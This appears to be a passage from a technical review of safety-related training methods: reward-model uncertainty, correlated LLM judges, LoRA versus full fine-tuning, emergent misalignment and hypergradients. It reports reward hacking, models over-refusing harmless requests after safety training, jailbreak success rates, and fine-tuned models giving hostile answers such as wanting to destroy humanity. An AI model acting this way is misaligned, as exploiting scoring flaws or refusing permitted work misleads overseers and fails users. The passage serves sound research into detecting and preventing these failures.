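In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a 3-billion-parameter policy. Their method, PURM, trains one reward model to output a mean score and a spread. They recorded the step at which each policy performed best and how often its answers at that step beat GPT-4o's, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Before this training, the policy won 14.6% of the time.

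| Reward | Step of best performance | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five models, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five models, minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
| Five models, variance-penalised | 896 | 47.8% |
| Several heads on one model | 832 | 40.7% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

The five-model ensembles delayed the decline by 40%, but only taking the minimum gave a higher peak than the single model, by just 1.2 points. The gains in the 44-million-parameter experiments were large by comparison, which suggests that ensembles delay the decline more reliably than they improve peak quality. The heads did worst, as expected if they share most of their errors, though their training also differed in other ways.

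Sun and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty rose on unfamiliar material by comparing ordinary chat with mathematics, legal questions, and text in Chinese and Japanese. The ensemble and the heads showed about the same uncertainty on all of them, whereas PURM's uncertainty was lower on chat than on the rest. One of the hacks they describe is directly relevant to safety training. A policy trained against the single model refused harmless requests that the PURM policy answered.

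PURM appears to have outlasted the ensembles by only one checkpoint, since all the steps in the table are multiples of 64. Its uncertainty measure also has a weakness, because it treats a response as less uncertain when its score distribution overlaps less with those of other responses. If two distributions both have a spread of 1, their overlap is 1 when their means are equal and 0.14 when their means are four points apart. A trick that earns an extreme score can therefore be rated less uncertain than an ordinary answer, unless the model also gives it a wider spread.

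### Correlated errors among AI judges

Developers increasingly use general language models as judges, and a panel of models from different companies looks more diverse than five copies of one reward model. Kohli tested such a panel, using nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

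The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

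Combining models from different companies helped only slightly. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different companies and about 0.44 between models from the same one. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli also cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that on some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

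Some of this correlation may come from ambiguous items, where the human majority's answer is not always the only reasonable one. But the panel was worth only 2.67 judges even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The correlation of 0.44 came from a different test, RewardBench, in which the judges picked the better of two responses and one was fixed as correct. The panel scored 92.7% on that test, and its best member scored 95.5%. These were prompted judges making yes-or-no errors, so the exact figure may not hold for trained reward models with continuous scores.

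The best member is a demanding standard, though, because identifying it requires knowing the correct answers. The average judge was right 67.5% of the time on the sentence task, so the panel's 72.0% was a clear improvement over a judge picked at random. Two effective members also halve the variance of the error.

Afrin and Shihab found a similar benefit with continuous scores. They had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. The panel chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and it overrated its choices less. None of the more elaborate weighting rules clearly beat the plain mean. The test was narrow because the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

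Measuring the shared error requires a standard outside the panel. For mathematics problems, that standard is the correct answer, but open-ended responses can usually only be checked against another judge, which makes errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in that judge's scores looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. They compared two outside judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

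## Low-rank adapters in place of full fine-tuning

Low-rank adapters are commonly used to save memory when training the policy, as well as in reward ensembles. They restrict the weight values training can reach but don't change the objective, whereas a faulty KL estimate or a mismatched sampler changes the objective's gradient. A run with adapters can therefore reduce the intended loss as much as full fine-tuning would and still produce a different model.

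### What a low-rank update can change

LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank r is usually far smaller than m or n, and α is a fixed scaling factor. B starts at zero and A at random values, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins.

Full fine-tuning of a 4096 by 4096 matrix trains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. This saves a lot of memory, because the optimiser stores extra values for every number it trains. The saving in computation is smaller, because each pass still uses all of W. Training on one token takes 33.9 million multiply-adds for this matrix instead of 50.3 million, according to the formula in Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 report *LoRA Without Regret*.

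Singular value decomposition (SVD) shows what a limit on rank means. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along the direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and outputs the result along the direction u. The v directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the u directions. The rank is the number of terms with a nonzero σ. A full update to the matrix above can have 4,096 such terms, whereas a rank-16 update has at most 16. If an input is perpendicular to all of the update's v directions, the update doesn't change the layer's output.

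### A different route through the weights

The best way to compress a finished update to rank r is to keep its r largest terms. LoRA doesn't do this, because it never computes the full update.

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix, η the step size and s = α/r. With plain gradient descent, the first step of full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG. In LoRA, the chain rule gives a gradient of sGAᵀ for B and sBᵀG for A. The gradient for A is zero at first because B is zero, so only B moves, and W changes by

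−ηs² G AᵀA

The factor AᵀA keeps only the part of the gradient in the r directions that A happened to start with, so the step leads to weights that full fine-tuning would not have reached. A then begins to change too, but the next gradient is computed at those weights.

Suppose the first step of full fine-tuning would add 2 and 1 to the diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix and change nothing else. The best rank-1 compression of that update adds 2 to the first diagonal entry and leaves the rest unchanged. If A starts as (0.6, 0.8), with s and η both 1, LoRA's first step instead adds (0.72, 0.96) to the first row and (0.48, 0.64) to the second. If the loss measured only the distance to a fixed target matrix, LoRA would normally still end up at the compressed version. A language model's loss is much more complicated, and many different sets of weights fit the same training data. Two methods can therefore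 reach equal scores on a task with different weights, and the resulting models may behave differently on everything the task didn't cover.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model's weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular value decompositions of weight matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing singular vectors, while LoRA added new ones, called *intruder dimensions*, that had large singular values and resembled none of the originals.

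They measure resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A singular vector y of the trained matrix is an intruder dimension if

max_i cos(y, x_i) < ε

where the x_i are all the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. To count intruders, their algorithm takes the ten singular vectors of the trained matrix with the largest singular values, compares each with every original vector, and counts those that stay below the threshold. It then adds up the counts over all the matrices in the model.

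The models were LLaMA2-7B, trained on code or mathematics; LLaMA-7B, trained to follow instructions; and RoBERTa-base, a small text classifier trained on six tasks. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had intruders among their top ten vectors. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to at least 256, but it produced none at rank 2,048 on mathematics, where it resembled full fine-tuning.

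Intruders would be a curiosity if they had no effect on behaviour. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this by taking the largest intruder in each trained matrix and changing only its size:

W_new = W′ + (λ − 1) σuvᵀ

Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. They then measured the model's accuracy on the new task and its *forgetting*, the rise in its loss on pretraining text. In LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics at rank 256, λ = 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and reduced test accuracy by 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model, λ = 0.7 also removed a third of the forgetting, with no loss of accuracy. Enlarging the intruders increased forgetting, as did shrinking original singular vectors of similar size, so shrinking just any large term would not have helped.

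The intervention is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting, and that performance on the new task doesn't depend on keeping them at full size. However, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of these experiments, even when both reached the same task accuracy. The exceptions came from training settings whose effect on forgetting did not show up in task accuracy. With a high learning rate, LoRA produced many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Fixing α at 8 instead of raising it with the rank also increased forgetting while leaving accuracy about the same.

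Repeated training also reversed the ranking of LoRA and full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Each task added new intruder dimensions, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. A developer who merges a new safety adapter after every round of testing would be training in a similar way, although none of the six tasks concerned safety.

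### When LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning

Early comparisons often showed LoRA performing worse than full fine-tuning on difficult tasks. Thinking Machines Lab found that much of this gap disappears under the right conditions. The lab varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and searched for the best learning rate in each case. On instruction-following and reasoning datasets of typical post-training size, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning in about the same number of steps.

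The adapters need to cover all the layers, especially the MLP layers, which hold most of a model's weights. Attention-only LoRA at rank 256 did worse than MLP-only LoRA at rank 128, although each trained about 250 million parameters. The adapters also need enough capacity for the dataset. If they have too little, learning slows down instead of stopping at a fixed loss.

Large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising LoRA's rank did not help. The researchers attribute this to LoRA's training a product of two matrices, which behaves differently from training one matrix directly.

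LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines Lab has no adequate theory to explain why. Developers who switch to LoRA often keep their old learning rate by mistake, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*. A paper that compares the two methods at the same learning rate may therefore attribute poor results to low rank when a badly chosen learning rate caused them.

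These results are compatible with the existence of intruder dimensions, because Thinking Machines Lab mainly measured how well a model learned its task, while Shuttleworth and colleagues measured what else had changed.

### How little reinforcement learning needs to store

Even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on two mathematics datasets. Thinking Machines Lab had expected this because reinforcement learning provides little information per response. The policy gradient for one response is ∇log π(y) multiplied by the advantage. The policy and the response determine ∇log π(y), so only the advantage adds information about what earns reward. If the reward is pass or fail, that is at most one bit per response, regardless of length. Supervised training provides a target at every token, which is roughly a thousand times as much information for a thousand-token response.

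One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, so it provided at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 3 million trainable parameters.

The bound is loose. When a model already passes 90% of the time, a pass-or-fail result carries only 0.47 bits on average. In RLHF, a reward model's score can carry more than one bit, but even a score with 1,000 distinguishable levels carries at most ten bits. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the argument may not extend beyond policy gradients, because other algorithms could learn more from each response.

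The bigger limitation for safety is that the argument addresses only whether the adapter has room for a solution. Many policies can earn the same reward, some by solving the task and others by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and the number of bits doesn't determine which one low-rank training will produce.

The argument also leaves open whether unused capacity is harmless. A higher rank lets the weights change in more directions, so a low rank may implicitly limit how far the policy drifts. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) study the link between low-rank adapters and policy stability in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*.

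### Refusal training and the loss of reasoning

Training models to reason at length often makes them less safe, and developers then train them to refuse harmful requests. Full fine-tuning on refusals tends to damage the models' reasoning, and researchers call this loss the *safety tax*. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, largely avoided the loss by using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

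One study compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with refusals. Every checkpoint was tested on harmful questions and on mathematics, science and programming. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their reasoning scores stayed close to those of the original models, with slight losses in a few cases. Rank-1 adapters were enough to achieve this. Full fine-tuning spread its changes over many more directions. Its updates had a *stable rank*, roughly the number of directions that carry most of an update, of 40 to 100 in most layers.

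*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in ordinary chat models and also tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. The researchers fully fine-tuned some models on refusals alone and others on refusals mixed with general data.

| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | Mathematics score | General knowledge score |
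|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.05% | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, refusals only | 0.05% | 60.4 | 67.2 |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 16.25% | 61.4 | 68.8 |
| LoRA, refusals only | 7.80% | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 18.30% | 45.8 | 54.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, refusals only | 0.05% | 32.6 | 9.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 15.30% | 42.0 | 63.4 |
| LoRA, refusals only | 0.45% | 45.6 | 53.5 |

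The knowledge score of 9.3 is far below the 25 expected from random guessing on this four-option test, so forgetting alone can't explain it. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that such models often refused harmless requests.

LoRA might look better only because it changes the model less. Consistent with this, full fine-tuning on refusals alone blocked the most jailbreaks. But with mixed data, full fine-tuning let through more jailbreaks than LoRA on both models and scored lower on mathematics. A smaller change of the same kind would not explain those results. That explanation fits better for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers without a reward model. When Qwen was trained this way on safety data alone, 29.4% of jailbreaks succeeded with LoRA, compared with 15.95% with full fine-tuning.

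Mou and colleagues attribute the result to the LoRA update being nearly at right angles to the main directions of the original weights, and so not interfering with them. This is hard to reconcile with intruder dimensions, which cause forgetting even though they too are nearly at right angles to every original direction. Part of the explanation is that the singular vectors of a square matrix span the whole space, so no new vector can be at right angles to all of them. The squares of its cosines with them must add up to 1. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a vector can have a cosine of just 1/64 with every original direction. Low similarity to each direction is therefore not enough to prevent interference. The size of the update also matters, as the experiments with λ showed.

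The explanation that Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer rests on a linear model in which reasoning and refusal use separate input directions. The refusal data also contain faint noise in the directions that reasoning uses. Because that noise is useless for predicting refusals, the best weights for the refusal data are zero there, and full fine-tuning eventually erases the reasoning skill. A LoRA update with exactly the rank that refusal needs uses all of it on refusal. Each surplus rank then erases one singular term of the reasoning skill, starting with the largest. The loss on the reasoning task is therefore at most about

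C · (r − r_needed) / d, where d = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Here C is the loss from erasing the whole skill, and d measures how evenly the skill is spread over its directions. Four surplus ranks cause a loss of at most 3.4% of C when d = 118.5, while a single surplus rank causes a loss of 83% of C when d = 1.2.

The theory predicts that LoRA protects complex skills better than simple ones. To test this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave refusal training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where the skill to protect was following instructions. LoRA had no useful advantage over full fine-tuning. This result only weakly supports the theory, because the model was also much smaller than the others and they assumed, without measuring, that following instructions is simpler than reasoning.

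### A gap that came from the learning rate

Developers also use LoRA to train safety classifiers, which sort prompts into safe and unsafe. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri et al., October 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on 29,095 labelled prompts, usually with 15 random seeds per method. The comparison used two matched models of 400 million parameters: an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and a decoder, which reads it from left to right.

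The first comparison used conventional learning rates, with LoRA's ten times higher than full fine-tuning's. Full fine-tuning led by 2.1 percentage points on the encoder (84.6% against 82.6%) and by about 2.7 on the decoder. In a follow-up test of six rates per method on the encoder, the best rate for each method was a quarter of the conventional one. The tenfold ratio was therefore right, but both conventional rates had been too high, which had hurt LoRA more. After retraining at the better rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, a difference well inside the 2-point margin set beforehand.

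LoRA was much more sensitive to the learning rate here than full fine-tuning was. At five times the conventional rate, its validation accuracy fell to 68.0%, compared with 83.2% for full fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, Thinking Machines Lab had found that LoRA tolerated a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning.

Small differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning on familiar prompts hid larger ones on other prompts. On harmless prompts that merely look harmful, the LoRA encoder raised a false alarm 37.9% of the time at the conventional rates, and the fully fine-tuned encoder 27.1%. An 8-billion-parameter model instructed to judge the prompts, without task-specific training, did so only 2–3% of the time. It also did better on adversarial prompts than every classifier Alderete and colleagues trained, although six of the eight classifiers beat its best score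 on familiar prompts.

### Broad misalignment from insecure code

The strongest sign that the choice of method can affect safety comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task can start to behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without disclosing them. The models then sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming, including misogynistic remarks and statements about wanting to destroy humanity.

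In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (July 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Runs with both methods used the same 6,000 examples of insecure code, while control runs used secure code. They sampled 800 answers per run to eight general questions and had another language model judge whether each was coherent and misaligned. They also ran the comparison with medical advice, some of it openly harmful and some good.

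| Training data | Misaligned answers, LoRA | Misaligned answers, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Harmful medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Training on insecure code produced clear broad misalignment only with LoRA, but training on harmful medical advice produced it with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning does not reliably prevent it. The code figures combine four random seeds, while the medical figures come from one.

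The LoRA and full fine-tuning runs used different training programs, hardware and learning rates (10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning). Drake and Eberstadt therefore ran LoRA through the full fine-tuning program at 2 × 10⁻⁵. The LoRA model still gave 3.5% misaligned answers, compared with 0.12% for full fine-tuning with the same seed.

Drake and Eberstadt's comparison is fairer to LoRA than its equal learning rates suggest. LoRA's best rate is usually ten times that of full fine-tuning, but they used a variant that divides α by √r, which multiplied BA by 11.3. In the Thinking Machines Lab experiments, the multiplier at rank 32 was 1. With the usual optimiser, the size of the first changes to W depends on the multiplier times the learning rate. If A starts at the same scale, Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA run at 2 × 10⁻⁵ was therefore equivalent, at least initially, to a LoRA run with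 a multiplier of 1 at about eleven times the full fine-tuning rate.

A more serious doubt about the size of the gap is that the model fully fine-tuned on insecure code answered most of the general questions with code. Only 87 of its 800 answers were coherent prose, so it had few chances to express a misaligned view. At half the learning rate, it wrote 429 coherent prose answers, of which 7 (1.6%) were misaligned. With rank-32 LoRA and the same seed, 6.1% of coherent prose answers were misaligned. By this measure, the difference between the methods is about fourfold instead of tenfold. Full fine-tuning may also cause a little broad misalignment, since the secure-code control gave one misaligned answer in 800.

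### The capacity explanation

Drake and Eberstadt propose that pretraining leaves the model with a general "misaligned persona", which they represent as a direction in its activations. They compute this direction by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Moving the model toward this persona makes it slightly better at predicting insecure code. On their account, a low-rank adapter can't easily learn a separate skill for writing insecure code, so training strengthens the persona instead, which then affects other answers. Full fine-tuning is flexible enough to teach the narrow skill alone. Harmful medical advice is close to general misalignment, so training on it produces broad misalignment with either method.

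Some measurements fit this account. The LoRA update from training on insecure code was 3.7 times as concentrated on the persona direction as a random update would be, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. But the effect did not appear for a second persona direction built without using any misaligned fine-tuned model.

Drake and Eberstadt also varied the adapter's rank. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, broad misalignment fell from 10.4% of answers at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. The order was the same at three times that learning rate. It reversed at a lower learning rate, where the rank-1 adapter learned nothing and gave no misaligned answers, while rank 64 gave 5.1%. They had predicted that rank 1 would always be worse, and they now treat the pattern as a joint effect of rank and the amount of training.

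The adapter probably has enough room to store the training data. The 6,000 examples had at most 1,024 tokens each, which comes to at most about 6.1 million bits under Thinking Machines Lab's estimate of about one bit per token. A rank-32 adapter has about 96 million trainable parameters even on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. If "capacity" explains the result, it must refer to which solutions are easy to reach in a short low-rank training run, and the experiments don't measure that directly.

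Model size complicates the explanation further. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the rank experiment on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Broad misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at low ranks. If low rank alone caused the shortcut, these models should have shown the peak too. For the 7-billion-parameter model, moving toward the persona did not make insecure code easier to predict, which would explain why the shortcut did not appear. These experiments used one seed and one learning rate per size, so they can't establish the size at which the effect begins.

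The effect disappeared when Drake and Eberstadt changed the data to describe the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. LoRA training then produced no misaligned answers out of 800 in any of three runs.

### Studying misalignment in small models

Safety researchers often train small models to misbehave so that they can study how misalignment arises and test ways to detect or remove it. LoRA is attractive for this work because it runs on modest hardware. Turner and colleagues, who released the harmful medical data, made misaligned models with up to 32 billion parameters but used full fine-tuning only up to 14 billion.

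A finding from a model fine-tuned with LoRA may depend on the adapter. If the LoRA update concentrates misalignment in a few directions, a technique that finds or removes those directions could look more effective than it would on a fully fine-tuned model. There is some evidence that full fine-tuning spreads misalignment more widely. When Drake and Eberstadt compressed the update from full fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, misalignment returned only gradually as they kept more of the update's singular terms.

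The error can also understate the effect. A researcher who trained only the 7-billion-parameter model on insecure code would have seen little cause for concern and missed the effect at 32 billion. The LoRA results still matter in their own right wherever customers fine-tune a model with adapters, because people then use the adapted model.

To check whether a result depends on the adapter, researchers can repeat at least one experiment with full fine-tuning on the same model and data, as an exact reference. They would need to tune the learning rate separately for each method and compare behaviour outside the training task, since equal scores on the task don't show that the models behave the same elsewhere. One run per method is too few. Drake and Eberstadt found that one of the five LoRA runs on insecure code produced no more misalignment than the secure-code control, so a study with a single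 seed could easily have missed the effect.

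## Hypergradients: tuning one training process through another

Developers can also make a model safer by changing the settings of its training method, such as the mix of data, the strength of a penalty or the reward. These settings affect the finished model only through an entire training run. *Bilevel optimisation* treats the choice of settings as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a model with the settings fixed, and the outer problem is to adjust the settings so that the trained model scores well on some other measure.

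Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customers' data, and some of the examples would teach it to help with harmful requests. The inner problem is to fit the model to the data, with an adjustable weight on each example. The outer problem is to find the weights that make the fitted model do best on a separate set of safe responses. In RLHF, the adjustable setting can be the reward instead of the example weights. The inner problem is then to train a policy on that reward, and the outer problem is to adjust the reward until people like what the policy writes.

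Trying combinations of thousands of settings would take far too many training runs. A hypergradient gives the effect of each setting on the outer measure, so the code can adjust all the settings at once.

### The exact formula

Let G(θ, λ) be the inner loss for model weights θ and setting λ, and let F(θ) be the outer loss. Inner training ends at θ*(λ), where the inner gradient is zero:

∇_θ G(θ*(λ), λ) = 0

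This holds for every value of λ, so the derivative of the left side with respect to λ is also zero:

H · dθ*/dλ + M = 0

H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights, which describes how sharply the inner loss curves in each direction. M describes how a change in the setting alters the inner gradient. Solving for dθ*/dλ, a step that the implicit function theorem justifies, and applying the chain rule to F gives the exact hypergradient:

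dF/dλ = −∇F(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ M

The inverse Hessian matters because a given change in the gradient moves the weights farther in directions where the loss curves less.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10^19 entries. Programs can avoid storing H by solving a system of linear equations step by step, but this takes many steps when the loss is much flatter in some directions than in others. The formula also requires θ*, so each adjustment of the settings needs a completed training run. *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (Sanu, Aragón and Bessa, 2026) points out that the formula can't tune a learning rate, because the learning rate affects the route to the minimum but not its position.

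### Shorter sums and simpler curvature

Another approach, *unrolling*, differentiates the training steps themselves. If the inner training uses gradient descent with step size η, the sensitivity of the weights to the setting changes at each step as follows:

dθ_(t+1)/dλ = (I − ηH) dθ_t/dλ − ηM

Here I is the identity matrix. If H and M stay constant and the starting weights don't depend on λ, the sensitivity after T steps is

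dθ_T/dλ = −η [ I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + … + (I − ηH)^(T−1) ] M

When the loss curves upward in every direction and the steps are small enough, η times the bracket approaches H⁻¹ as T grows, so unrolling and the exact formula agree in the limit.

Practical methods shorten or simplify this sum. Stopping the inner training early makes T small. *Truncated backpropagation* lets the training continue but differentiates only the last K steps, which saves memory because the program can discard everything before them. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a *Neumann series*, which computes the first few terms of the bracket at the final weights. *First-order* methods drop the second derivatives in H, so every factor (I − ηH) becomes I. A still simpler method replaces H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in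 all directions.

*Penalty methods* avoid second derivatives in a different way. They find one set of weights, θ*, that minimises G, and another, θ_c, that minimises F + cG for a large penalty weight c. The hypergradient is then approximately

c [ ∂G/∂λ at θ_c − ∂G/∂λ at θ* ]

*Fully First-Order Algorithms for Online Non-Convex Bilevel Optimization* (Jia and Chen, 2026) states that a small c gives a biased answer, while a large c can produce gradients so large that training becomes unstable. In the variant from *Bridging Constraints and Stochasticity* (Phan and Wang, 2025), the bias is proportional to a number α, and the two penalty weights are 1/α² and 1/α⁴. Halving the bias therefore means multiplying the weights by 4 and 16, respectively.

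### Fifty steps with one steep and one flat direction

An invented example shows that these errors can change the hypergradient's direction as well as its length. A model has two weights, and the inner loss pulls both toward the setting λ, one strongly and one weakly:

G = ½ · 1 · (θ₁ − λ)² + ½ · 0.01 · (θ₂ − λ)²

The outer loss is F = θ₁ − 3θ₂. At the end of training both weights equal λ, so F = −2λ. The exact hypergradient is therefore −2, which means that raising λ makes the finished model better.

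For a direction with curvature h, the computed sensitivity after 50 steps is 1 − (1 − ηh)^50, while the exact sensitivity is 1. With η = 0.1, the steep direction has ηh = 0.1 and the flat one has ηh = 0.001.

| Method | Sensitivity of θ₁ | Sensitivity of θ₂ | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Training stopped after 50 steps | 0.995 | 0.049 | +0.85 |
| Finished run, last 50 steps differentiated | 0.995 | 0.049 | +0.85 |
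| Neumann series with 50 terms | 0.995 | 0.049 | +0.85 |
| 50 steps without second derivatives | 5 | 0.05 | +4.85 |
| Identity matrix for H⁻¹ | 1 | 0.01 | +0.97 |

Every substitute has the wrong sign, so the code would lower λ and make the finished model worse. A penalty method gives the correct −2 if it fully solves both of its minimisation problems. If it takes only 50 steps from θ* toward θ_c, with step size η/c, it also gives +0.85.

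This error would not show up in training logs. If training stops early, after 50 steps, +0.85 is the exact gradient of the outer loss at that point, so the logged loss would fall steadily as λ fell. The hypergradient has the correct sign only after about 400 steps and comes within 10% of −2 after about 2,700.

### A bound and its assumptions

The terms missing from a Neumann series of K terms add up to (I − ηH)^K H⁻¹. If every direction has a curvature of at least μ and η is no larger than one over the greatest curvature, then

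error ≤ (1 − ημ)^K · ‖∇F‖ · ‖M‖ / μ

*Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) proves that the error of truncated backpropagation also shrinks exponentially with K under similar assumptions. This decay can still be slow. In the example above, μ is 0.01, so 50 steps lower the bound by only 5%, and lowering it by 99% takes about 4,600 steps.

The key assumption is *strong convexity*, which means that the inner loss curves upward by at least μ in every direction and so has a single minimum. Neural networks violate this assumption because many sets of weights fit the data equally well. The loss is therefore completely flat in some directions, which makes μ zero and the bound infinite. Training also usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, but the derivation of the exact formula assumes that it gets there.

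If the inner loss is not strongly convex, the hypergradient may not exist. Suppose the inner loss is λθ, with θ restricted to between −1 and 1. The best θ is 1 when λ is negative and −1 when λ is positive, so the trained model jumps as λ crosses zero. Wu, Gong and colleagues cite a proof that the outer objective can be discontinuous in this way when the inner problem is convex but not strongly convex.

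### Measured errors

In September 2026, Sanu and colleagues, who work on engineering design, compared estimated hypergradients with true ones. They used a benchmark with two outer and two inner variables, where the exact answer has a formula, and tested 225 settings with 100 random starting points each. After a few inner steps, the estimates pointed in nearly the same direction as the true hypergradient. With more steps, their cosine similarity to it fell, and they eventually became several orders of magnitude longer than it.

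This is the opposite of the invented example, in which more steps helped. Sanu and colleagues attribute the decline to the numerical instability of long matrix products. Negative curvature probably contributes, since they found the inner problem was convex in only part of the range. With a curvature of −0.5 and η = 0.1, each factor is 1.05, and the product reaches about 11 after 50 steps and 17,000 after 200. Dropping the second derivatives made the estimates more stable because it removed these factors.

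In the same benchmark, stopping early moved the apparent best setting away from the true one, and the shift disappeared only after enough inner steps. Sanu and colleagues therefore start with one or two steps, add more when progress stalls, and begin each inner run from the final weights of the previous one.

Even in well-behaved problems, unrolling for longer can temporarily make the derivative less accurate. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) reports that smaller steps reduce this effect but slow training, and that leaving the early steps out of the differentiation also helps. However, this truncation can introduce an error of its own.

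The best-known problem caused by a short horizon is badly chosen learning rates. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, tuned learning rates to minimise the loss after a limited number of training steps. Even with 100 steps, the method chose rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude, and the resulting networks did much worse than ones with a fixed rate chosen by hand. The method had enough time to optimise its short-term goal well, so the poor results came from the goal rather than from incomplete tuning.

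A simple model with a quadratic loss and noisy gradients illustrates how the bias arises. Lowering the learning rate immediately lowers the loss by reducing random movement along steep directions. It also nearly stops progress along flat directions, but the effect of this on the loss shows up only much later. The bias disappears in this model if there is no noise or if all directions are equally steep, but training a neural network usually involves both noise and unequal curvature.

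A short horizon does no harm when the real training is equally short, as in methods that teach a model to adapt from a few examples. In *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018) found that differentiating through only a few steps often worked about as well as using the exact gradient, with far less memory and half the computing time. Their tasks included tuning settings and learning to adapt, so the result may not hold for long language-model runs.

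Exact gradients through long training runs have also become more practical. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computes a *metagradient*, the derivative of the outcome through every step of the actual run, for models with up to 2 billion parameters. This method doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but it requires a *metasmooth* training procedure, in which small changes to the settings have predictable effects. Getting one meant modifying the training itself. Where such changes are possible, the metagradient can be used as an exact reference for checking estimates that take less compute.

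### Influence functions and the question they answer

The inverse Hessian also appears in *influence functions*, which researchers use to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. If the setting is the weight of one training example z with loss ℓ(z), then M is simply ∇ℓ(z). The estimated effect of giving z slightly more weight on some measure F of behaviour is

−∇Fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

A large value suggests that the example helped to cause the behaviour, so a developer investigating harmful answers could look at those examples first.

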